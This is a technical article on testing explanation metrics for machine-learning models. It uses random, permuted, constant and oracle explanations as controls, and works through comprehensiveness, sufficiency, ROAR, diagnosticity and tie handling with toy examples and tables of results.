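# Testing explanation metrics with random, constant and oracle explanations

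## What explanation metrics measure and why they need controls

An explanation metric takes a machine-learning model and an explanation of it, and returns a number meant to measure how well the explanation describes the model. Researchers use these numbers to compare explanation methods, or to vet a single explanation before someone acts on it. To check whether the numbers can be trusted, they test the metric on explanations whose quality they already know, such as a list of random scores, and see whether it rates them correctly. These explanations serve as controls, as in a laboratory test.

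Researchers adopted metrics because looking at explanations had proved a poor way to judge them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported the method only with individual examples that looked reasonable. The number of metrics has since grown. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups.

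### Attributions, neuron descriptions and written reasons

An attribution gives each input feature an importance score for one prediction. The features may be the words of a review, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. A rationale is coarser because it only marks some features as important, without scoring them. Keeping only the highest-scoring features turns an attribution into a rationale.

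A neuron description is a short text, such as "pets", describing the inputs that activate one internal unit of a neural network. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any single number that the network computes from its input as a unit. This includes single neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split a layer's activity into more readable parts. In their view, the description should approximate the whole function from input to activation, so it has to be accurate for inputs that don't activate the unit as well as those that do.

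Written reasons are sentences, now usually generated by a language model, about why a model gave an output. They include chain-of-thought text, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 groups of metrics that apply to attributions but only two with documented use on written reasons, so most of the evidence about how metrics behave comes from attributions.

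### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may do the most harm. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and wrongly assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

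They also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but entirely unfaithful. The system explains its answers by highlighting random content words in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and perform better at their task. But the highlights are unrelated to which parts of the text produced the answer.

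Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor user performance can measure faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Human-marked answers can't measure faithfulness either, because they record what a person thinks the model should have used. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark of texts in which annotators marked the evidence for each label. Its metrics include overlap with those marks, which the paper treats as a measure of plausibility only.

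Inspection can also mislead when an explanation looks wrong. Suppose a heatmap for a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the image where there is no lung. The explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on the hospital's stamp. Nauta and colleagues stress that visual inspection cannot distinguish a flawed explanation from a flawed model. For written explanations, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that a persuasive text may still miss the computations that influenced the output.

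### The main families of metric

Most metrics belong to one of five families:

- Removal-based faithfulness: the evaluator deletes or replaces the features that the explanation marks as important and records how far the model's output moves.
- Robustness: the evaluator changes the input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes.
- Complexity: the evaluator measures how much a reader has to take in, for example how many features share the importance.
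- Agreement with a known answer: the evaluator compares the explanation with a reference, which either human annotators or the builders of a specially constructed model or task supply.
- Simulation: a person, another model or a fixed formula tries to predict the model's behaviour from the explanation, and the evaluator scores the predictions.

A metric's formula determines what it measures, and its name is an unreliable guide to which family it belongs to. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the same property is called robustness in one paper and stability in another, or even fidelity, which is otherwise a common synonym for faithfulness.

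The form of simulation depends on the kind of explanation. For neuron descriptions, a language model can read the description and predict the neuron's activation on a set of inputs; the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For models of tabular data, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a formula instead of a reader. They extract a curve for each feature's effect from the explanation, add the curves without fitting any weights, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data.

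The two removal-based metrics that recur most often in this literature are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues defined for rationales. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and let R be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Both scores use the probability of the class predicted from the full input, even if the model would predict another class from the shortened input. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 without the marked words and is 0.80 with only the marked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10. Both results are good, because the prediction depended on the marked words and those words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text. The name "sufficiency"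 is misleading, since a large score means the rationale is insufficient. The score is negative when the model is more confident on the rationale than on the full text.

To score an attribution, evaluators usually take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the five results. DeYoung and colleagues offered both formulas as a first attempt and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

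### Why a raw score is hard to read

The formula for comprehensiveness doesn't determine whether a score of 0.55 is good. To measure accuracy, an evaluator compares predictions with correct labels, but for a large neural network there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. Dembinsky and colleagues also observe that few metrics come with any threshold for a good explanation.

The score also depends on things other than the explanation. If a review contains the same evidence twice, deleting one copy may barely change the model's prediction, so a rationale that correctly marks only that copy can get a low comprehensiveness score. The replacement value, which the evaluator puts in place of a removed feature, also affects the score. For example, a black pixel may be neutral in one image and strong evidence in another.

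Metrics often disagree, which limits how much one can learn by using several and trusting what they agree on. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four attributions of a sentiment classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One came from LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Another came from word omission, which scores each word by the drop in probability when that word is missing. Sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last. A second metric measures the fraction of words one must delete, in order of importance, before the predicted class flips. It ranked LIME first and word omission last.

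The same disagreement appears on a larger scale. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics across its datasets and models, while two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the usual conclusion from similar earlier findings, that evaluators should report several metrics and treat none as authoritative. This is sensible, but when the metrics conflict, readers still can't tell which to believe.

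Part of the conflict comes from ambiguity in the explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a small four-feature model. The model outputs 20 when all four features are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They then score three attributions. They compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency from each attribution's top two features, using the model's output in place of a probability. Infidelity in this example is the mean squared difference between each feature's score and the drop in output when that feature alone is removed.

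| Attribution (features 1 to 4) | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first exactly matches the drop in output from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero, but it comes last on the other two metrics because the features interact. Keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of just 1, however much the output falls when feature 1 is removed from the full set.

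All three metrics are calculated correctly. An attribution can be read as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes, as a ranking, or as a way of selecting a set of features, and the right reading can't be determined from the numbers alone. Shanklin and colleagues argue that it depends on how the explanation will be used. A tester therefore can't call an explanation "correct" and expect every faithfulness metric to rank it first, but has to state what the explanation is supposed to be correct about.

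### How controls work

Controls can test a metric without knowing the true quality of any explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that any metric implies an ordering of explanations of the same model. A test can therefore use a pair in which one explanation is certainly better and check whether the metric gives it the better score. Chan and colleagues quantified this idea as diagnosticity, the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful explanation in such a pair higher.

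Chan and colleagues note that building the pairs is circular, because it requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful, and how to measure faithfulness is still in dispute. They therefore paired an explanation from an established attribution method, which uses the model, with random numbers generated without it. The first is very probably the more faithful of the two.

An explanation known to carry no information about the model is a negative control, and a sound faithfulness metric should score it low. Random explanations are the simplest kind. A permuted explanation is a real one whose values someone has reassigned to the wrong places; a constant explanation is the same for every input; and an input-only explanation, such as an edge map of a photograph, comes from the input without any use of the model. A positive control is an explanation known to be correct, which a sound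 faithfulness metric should score high. It is also called an oracle explanation, and it requires a model or task built so that the answer is known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses systems of that sort, among them small networks compiled from a known program, to measure how quickly different metrics tell good explanations from bad ones. (Another family of tests keeps the explanation method and randomises the model.)

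"Low" and "high" apply to metrics of faithfulness. A metric of something else owes these controls different scores:

| Control | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores, redrawn for each input | low | low | depends on how one draws the scores |
| Attribution with its scores shuffled among the features | low | low if the shuffle differs between inputs | same as before the shuffle |
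| Constant explanation | low, unless the model uses the same features everywhere | perfect | the same for every input |
| Input-only explanation | low | depends on the procedure | no fixed expectation |
| Oracle explanation | high | no fixed expectation | no fixed expectation |

A constant explanation never changes, so a robustness metric that gives it a perfect score is working properly. Shuffling an attribution's scores among the features does not change the value of a complexity metric, because such metrics depend only on the set of scores, not on which feature has which score. Even an oracle explanation can score poorly on metrics other than faithfulness. If a model uses forty features, its correct explanation is long, and if its reasoning changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, its correct explanation is unstable.

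Selbæk and Hammer's experiments illustrate this distinction. They damaged explanations of models on 13 real datasets by known amounts and counted how often each metric ranked the intact version higher. Complexity did so in 32 per cent of cases and sparseness, a closely related metric, in 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Random noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features, and both metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance in this way. The result shows that someone who reads a good complexity score as a sign of a faithful explanation will be wrong more often than right on pairs like these, though it is no evidence that the metrics measure concentration badly.

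### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows what the scores of controls look like. It has four features and computes

f = 4a + 2b + c + 0d

All four inputs are 1, so the output is 7. An explanation ranks the features from most to least important. The metric removes features in that order by setting them to 0, and averages the total drops in f after removing the top one, the top two and the top three. This is comprehensiveness averaged over several lengths, with f in place of a probability. Removing all four features would not help distinguish explanations, since every order then gives a drop of 7.

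The oracle order can be read off the coefficients: a, b, c, d.

| Explanation | Drop after one, two and three removals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle order: a, b, c, d | 4, 6, 7 | 17/3 (5.67) |
| Slightly wrong order: b, a, c, d | 2, 6, 7 | 5.0 |
| Random order, on average | 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 | 3.5 |
| Reverse order: d, c, b, a | 0, 1, 3 | 4/3 (1.33) |

The random row is an average over all 24 possible removal orders. In a random order, each feature has a 1/4 chance of being removed first, a 1/2 chance of being among the first two removed, and a 3/4 chance of being among the first three. The expected drops are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of 7.

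The metric passes because the oracle scores highest, the near miss scores slightly lower, and chance scores well below both. A random ordering of the four features has an expected score of 3.5. On its own, that raw score could misleadingly suggest a respectable explanation, because it means that the removals took away half of the model's output on average. No explanation can reach 7, because even the right order removes only a in the first step. A perfect answer scores only 2.17 points above chance, and swapping the two most important features lowers the score by 0.67.

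The reverse order scores 1.33, far below chance, although it is as informative as the oracle, because anyone who knew it was reversed could recover the true order from it. An explanation that carries no information scores 3.5 on average, while one that is systematically wrong scores 1.33. Individual random orders have scores spread across the whole range. Exactly half of the 24 orders score above 3.5, because reversing an order moves its score the same distance to the other side of 3.5.

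These scores depend on the replacement value. If it were 1, removing features would change nothing, and every order, including the oracle, would score 0. The results also depend on the model's features not interacting. Removing some features therefore lowers the output by exactly the amount those features would preserve if they alone were kept. As a result, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to 7, and they always rank two equally long rationales the same way. The conflict between the two metrics that Shanklin and colleagues constructed requires a model whose features interact.

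A metric can also pass a control and still be unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests for metrics of neuron descriptions as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. In the toy model, a cruder metric that removes only the top feature gives the oracle 4, the average random order 1.75 and the reverse order 0, so it passes all the same comparisons. But it also gives 4 to the order a, d, b, c, which has three of the four features in the wrong place.

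## Random explanations as the lower reference point

In the toy model, a random order of the four features scored 3.5 on average. This average is the metric's lower reference point, and a real explanation has to score clearly above it to be credited with describing the model. Evaluators can't calculate the average for a large network from its coefficients, so they estimate it by scoring random explanations.

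### Making a random explanation

The simplest way to generate a random explanation is to draw each feature's score independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, without running the model. If a metric uses only the ranking, ranking the features in random order gives the same lower reference point, because independent uniform scores make every order equally likely.

To test a rationale, the evaluator compares it with random sets of the same number of words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) draws 50 such sets for each text and reports a win rate, the share of the sets that the real rationale beats. In its example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. Keeping only the rationale, "gorgeous" and "seductive", yields 0.72, so the rationale preserves 0.22 of the 0.28 that the full text added,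 or 79 per cent. If 46 of the 50 random sets preserve less than this, the win rate is 92 per cent.

The sizes have to match because a large random set is hard to beat. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) found that on short texts, real rationales beat random ones more often as both grew longer, up to a length beyond which the random set usually contained enough of the evidence to do well. In the toy model, the oracle order's lead over the average random order likewise rises from 2.25 after one removal to 2.5 after two, then falls to 1.75 after three.

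Some metrics use the scores themselves, so the distribution of the scores also matters. Zhao and Aletras proposed "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out part of the vector of numbers representing each word, in proportion to the word's score. Under soft comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.5 loses half of its numbers on average. An attribution with high scores throughout therefore removes more of the text than one with low scores, whichever words it ranks first. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this bias and corrects it by comparing methods at the same expected amount of retained information.

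The toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the metric sets each feature to 0 with a probability equal to its score. The oracle's scores, written as shares of the output, are 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 0, so the expected drop is (16 + 4 + 1)/7 = 3. Uniform random scores average 1/2, which gives a larger expected drop of 3.5 because they remove two features on average, compared with one for the oracle. Rescaling the random scores so that they also add up to 1 reduces their expected drop to 1.75.

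### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, compared image attributions with random ones on a large scale. Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), addressed a weakness of removal-based metrics. A photograph with most of its pixels blanked out looks like nothing the network saw in training, so accuracy may collapse because the input is strange, even if the removed pixels held little information. ROAR works as follows:

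1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy means a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, leaving the informative ones until last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

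The random control gave a similar result on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The classifier's accuracy on intact images was 76.68 per cent. Removing a random 90 per cent of pixels lowered accuracy to 0.5 per cent without retraining, but only to 63.53 per cent when the classifier was retrained on the altered images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the classifier had been trained on.

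The table gives accuracy after retraining with 90 per cent of pixels removed.

| How the removed pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

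The gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backprop discards negative signals while computing the gradient. All three did worse than random here. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but in their full results, guided backprop did slightly better than random at 10 per cent removal on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. The first averages the squared gradients and the second takes their variance, and both did far better than random.

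The basic methods failed partly because of how the benchmark turned their scores into a ranking. A pixel with a strongly negative gradient is ranked at the bottom, although the network is very sensitive to it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which moves such pixels to the top, all three methods did slightly better than random. The original result is therefore weak evidence that gradients contain no information about the network.

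Retraining also changes what the benchmark measures. If two regions of an image carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the retrained network can learn to use the other. A correct attribution then gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove several different fractions of the pixels, partly in the hope of detecting it.

The lower reference point depends heavily on the kind of noise. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two random controls, one erasing scattered pixels and the other erasing a single rectangle of the same total area at random. With 90 per cent of the image gone, accuracy was 61.95 per cent for scattered pixels and 5.33 per cent for the rectangle. Neither control uses the model, but scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels that carry much the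 same information, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

An attribution can therefore beat scattered noise just by being smooth. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet when Song and colleagues blurred a range of attributions and control maps, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful methods in the table tended to remove whole objects, so some of their lead over random may come from the shape of what they removed. To find out how much, an evaluator could blur random noise until neighbouring pixels differ by as much as they do in the real attributions. For attributions that give most pixels a score of zero, the noise should have the same share of zeros.

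### Diagnosticity

ROAR takes the metric as given and uses random explanations to judge attribution methods. Chan and colleagues reversed the roles, assuming that the methods beat random explanations and using the comparison to judge metrics. Write u ≻ v for "u is more faithful than v", and u ≻F v for "metric F gives u the better score". Diagnosticity is then the conditional probability

D(F) = P(u ≻F v | u ≻ v)

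In practice, Chan and colleagues require only that u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small:

Dε(F) = P(u ≻F v | P(u ≻ v) > 1 − ε)

They prove that the two quantities differ by less than ε. Let δ, which is smaller than ε, be the probability that u is not in fact the more faithful explanation, and let w be the probability that F gives u the better score in such a case. Then

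Dε(F) = (1 − δ)D(F) + δw = D(F) + δ(w − D(F))

Both w and D(F) are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the last term can shift the result by at most δ. If ε is 0.05 and the measured diagnosticity is 76 per cent, the true value must lie between 71 and 81 per cent.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which Chan and colleagues assume is small without measuring it. The proof also assumes that the metric performs as well on the tested pairs as on pairs in general. This is doubtful, because comparing an explanation with noise is easy. A metric might separate nearly every real explanation from random numbers but fail to tell a good explanation from a slightly better one, which is what someone choosing between two attribution methods needs. The bound is best read as covering only pairs like those tested.

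To build the pairs, Chan and colleagues repeat the following steps 8,000 times for each dataset and model:

1. Draw a text at random from the test set.
2. Draw one of six attribution procedures at random and use it to compute u.
3. Give each word an independent uniform score between 0 and 1 to produce v.
4. Add the pair (u, v) to the collection.

The estimate of diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric gives u a strictly better score. The six procedures are LIME, word omission, and two variants each of plain gradients (which the paper calls saliency maps) and integrated gradients. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, so one variant takes their mean and the other takes their length as a vector, which ignores signs.

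The experiment used two collections of film reviews and one of news articles, with two classifiers: BERT, a pretrained language model, and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). It tested four metrics besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The top-word flip is 1 if deleting the highest-scoring word changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. The flip fraction is the share of words deleted before the class flips. The correlation metric measures how well the scores track the loss of probability when words are removed. Monotonicity measures how well they track the probability as words are added back in ascending order of importance. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

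| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.69 | 75.53 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.60 | 75.14 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.34 | 74.87 | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.91 | 70.97 | 87 |
| Flip fraction | 67.62 | 64.04 | 39 |
| Top-word flip | 8.07 | 10.47 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity and need little computation. The gaps between the leading metrics on the CNN are too small to rank them, since the sampling error for 8,000 pairs is about half a percentage point. Even on the best metric, random numbers scored at least as well as the explanation they were paired with in almost a quarter of cases. That error rate matters when vetting a single explanation, but averaging over many texts reduces it when comparing methods.

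### Ties

The top-word flip has a diagnosticity of only 8 per cent, but most of the other 92 per cent of pairs are probably ties rather than cases where the random explanation scored higher. Deleting one word seldom changes the predicted class, so both explanations in a pair usually score 0, and the strict comparison counts this as a failure. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting the top word changed at most 14 per cent of decisions. A metric that returned the same number for every explanation would have a diagnosticity of 0 on this definition, although it would favour neither random nor real explanations.

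Counting each tie as half a win removes the distortion:

corrected diagnosticity = (wins + ½ ties) / pairs

Guessing then scores 50 per cent, and so does a metric that always ties. An equivalent formula is ½(1 + share of wins − share of losses). For the top-word flip on BERT, the share of wins is 8.07 per cent, so the corrected figure cannot exceed 54 per cent. Chan and colleagues don't report losses. If losses made up 2 per cent of pairs, the corrected figure would be 53 per cent, and the metric would be right on four out of five of the pairs it separated. It would still be of little use for vetting single explanations, because it would tie on most pairs.

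In the toy model, the slightly wrong order b, a, c, d scored 5.0. It beats 20 of the 24 possible orders, ties with itself and loses to three. Its strict success rate is therefore 20/24, or 83.3 per cent, and its corrected rate is 20.5/24, or 85.4 per cent. Suppose the model assigns the class "high" whenever its output exceeds 2. Removing any single feature from the full input leaves an output of at least 3, so the class never changes and the top-feature flip gives every order a score of 0, including the oracle. All 24 comparisons are ties, so the strict rate is 0 and the corrected rate is 50 per cent. The corrected rate correctly reflects that the metric provides no information here.

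The correction could also change the order of the metrics in the table. Comprehensiveness uses probabilities with many decimal places, so exact ties should be rare. The flip fraction can take only a limited number of values in a short text, and it is 1 for both explanations if the class never changes, even after every word is removed. If 18 per cent of the flip fraction's pairs on BERT were ties, its corrected figure would match that of comprehensiveness.

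Later tests of written explanations gave similar results. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports a diagnosticity of 0.008 for a yes-or-no metric and 0.824 for a version that used the change in the model's prediction score. Basu and Chakraborty's win rate also gives no credit for ties, and their significance test counts ties against the explanation. The p-value is (1 + the number of random sets that score at least as well) / (1 + the total number of random sets). With the toy model's 24 orders as the random sample, the explanation that scores 5.0 gets (1 + 4)/(1 + 24) = 0.20, which would not usually count as significant.

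### Do real explanations beat random ones?

ROAR casts doubt on the assumption behind diagnosticity, because three well-known methods scored below random even though they consult the model. If an explanation really is worse than a random one, a sound metric should score the random explanation higher, but diagnosticity would count that correct ranking against the metric.

Basu and Chakraborty found more cases of this kind in text. They tested explanations based on attention (the weights with which a language model combines information from different words) and on gradients, for seven models and four English datasets. When they deleted the words outside the rationale, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 combinations, 14 of which used gradients. In some film reviews, the gradient ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous", and the rationale scored worse than every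 random set.

The count of 18 overstates how often explanations are clearly worse than random, because nine of the win rates are within five points of 50 per cent, roughly the margin of error the paper reports for other combinations. Some failures are too large to be noise, such as the 29.5 per cent win rate for gradients from GPT-2, an older language model, on a dataset of logical inferences.

The result can also depend on how the words are removed. On the same inference dataset, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion, but 42.6 per cent when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the words with words from other texts. Anyone who reports that an explanation is worse than random therefore needs to state the removal procedure.

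Zhao and Aletras repeated the diagnosticity test with a different set of methods and got much lower figures. Averaged over four datasets, comprehensiveness reached 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing without ties. They used normalised versions of the two metrics, which set negative values to zero. If the model's confidence rises when each of the two rationales is removed, both explanations get a comprehensiveness of zero and tie. The paper does not report how many pairs tied. With half credit for ties, comprehensiveness would exceed 0.5 if more than 21 per cent of pairs tied, and sufficiency if more than 30 per cent did.

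Ties may not be the only cause. In one medical abstract, much of the rationale from the attribution method DeepLift repeated the same few words, including a drug name. A random rationale covered more varied words and got a higher comprehensiveness score, 0.853 against 0.813. Results also varied by attribution method. On news articles, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.505 when the real explanations came from attention and 0.314 when they came from gradients multiplied by the input. The metric, texts and classifier design were the same in both cases, so diagnosticity depends on the explanations as well as the metric. Diagnosticity figures from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same attribution methods.

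### The circularity objection

Some attribution methods remove words, just as the metrics do. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a removal-based metric is itself an attribution method, and that scoring other methods with it measures how similar they are to it. Comprehensiveness for a single word is exactly the word-omission score. In a 20-word sentence, the top 5 per cent is one word, so no explanation of that length can score higher than word omission, whether or not deleting words is a good way to find out what the model used.

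Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a BERT sentiment classifier, where each of three attribution methods did best on the metric that most resembled it. The methods were word omission, also called leave-one-out; Marg, which scores a word by averaging over likely replacements for it; and HEDGE, which scores a span of text by replacing everything else with a neutral padding symbol. When the metric deleted words, word omission came first with 0.541, ahead of Marg with 0.477. When the metric replaced words with likely alternatives, Marg came first with 0.391, ahead of word omission with 0.378. HEDGE was last both times, but it came first when Ju and colleagues changed the metric to replace the unimportant words with padding.

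Like word omission, Shapley values depend on removing features, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). These widely used attributions average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. When methods and metrics both rely on removal, they share the same limitations, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

In Chan and colleagues' results, about a third of the pairs come from word omission and LIME, which both work by altering the text. Even if comprehensiveness scored the explanation above the random one in all of those pairs, it would have to do so in about 65 per cent of the rest to reach its overall 76.7 per cent on BERT. The rest come from gradient methods, which delete no words, so by this rough calculation the metric does separate explanations from noise without help from circularity.

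Integrated gradients also compares the text with an uninformative reference input, which arguably resembles removal, so only the plain gradients, a third of the pairs, may be independent of the metric. If comprehensiveness did no better than guessing on those, a success rate of 90 per cent on the others would still produce the overall figure. Checking this would require separate figures for each procedure, but the published results pool all six.

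Ju and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not use removal-based metrics to compare attribution methods. Their experiment supports this for closely competing methods, where the best-scoring method depended on the removal procedure. It included no random explanations, so it does not show whether the same metrics can distinguish a real attribution from noise.

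## Explanations damaged by a known amount

Testers take a real explanation and damage it in steps, from slight errors to nonsense. They then check whether the metric gives the damaged versions lower scores, which shows whether it can detect errors less severe than pure noise.

In the toy model, swapping the last two features of the oracle order gives a, b, d, c. The drops become 4, 6 and 6, so the averaged comprehensiveness score falls from 5.67 to 5.33. The cruder metric that removes only the top feature gives both orders a score of 4, so it does not detect the swap.

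A tester who uses a ladder doesn't need to know how good the intact explanation is, only that the damage made it worse. That assumption fails if the intact explanation is systematically wrong, because damage can then improve it. For example, shuffling the toy model's reverse order raises its expected score from 1.33 to 3.5, so a metric that scores the shuffled version higher is correct.

### Turning explanations into predictors

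Selbæk and Hammer built a ladder for models of tabular data, partly to test their own metric, which rebuilds a model's predictions by adding up one curve for each feature's effect. The rebuilt prediction is

g(x) = α + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

where cⱼ is the curve for feature j, centred to average zero, and the constant α sets the overall level. The score is R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that g reproduces on unseen data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

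Selbæk and Hammer compare four explanation methods, two of which produce curves directly. Partial dependence (PDP) sets a feature to a chosen value in every row of the data and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in prediction across narrow intervals of the feature. The other two, SHAP, which computes Shapley values, and LIME, explain one prediction at a time. To get curves from these two, Selbæk and Hammer sort the examples by the feature's value into 20 groups of equal size, average the attributions in each group, and join the averages with straight lines. LIME gives slopes, so they first multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean.

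They fit only α. A flexible learner trained on the curves could repair a damaged explanation or learn patterns from the data that were missing from the explanation, so the score would partly measure the learner.

They also warn against an alternative that predicts a new example by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby examples. The SHAP values for an example always add up to the model's prediction minus the average prediction. The totals therefore contain the model's predictions no matter how the values are divided among the features, so invented values with the same totals would score equally well. Shuffling each example's values among its features would reveal the flaw, because the score would not change.

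### Three ways to damage a curve

Suppose a curve consists of values v₁ to v_K at K points along the feature's range, and let s be their standard deviation. Selbæk and Hammer damage it in three ways:

- Permuted: vₖ becomes v_π(k), where π is a random reordering of the K points.
- Randomised: vₖ becomes ηₖ − η̄, where each ηₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and η̄ is the average of the ηₖ.
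- Graded noise: vₖ becomes vₖ + ζₖ, where ζₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σs.

The permuted control shuffles values within a single feature's curve, not between features. If risk rises steadily with age in the intact curve, the permuted curve has the same effects attached to the wrong ages. The randomised control keeps only the typical size of the effects. For graded noise, σ ranges from 0.1 to 4. The noise is proportional to s, so it does comparable damage to features with large and small effects.

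The experiment used 13 public datasets with 270 to 8,192 rows, on subjects such as wine quality, spam and concrete strength. Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines on each dataset, and repeated everything over 20 random splits. They excluded another dataset because a single model's PDP reconstruction was bad enough to dominate every average, so the averages understate how badly PDP can fail.

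| Explanation | Intact | Permuted | Randomised | Intact, with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 | 0.762 |

The metric passes because permuted curves score below zero for every method, and the score falls steadily as noise increases, crossing zero when σ is between 1 and 2.

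The fall from intact to permuted is 1.454 for ALE and 0.758 for LIME. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its slopes towards zero, and the resulting nearly flat curves do little harm to a prediction even when they are wrong, so the larger fall for ALE doesn't mean that it contained twice as much information.

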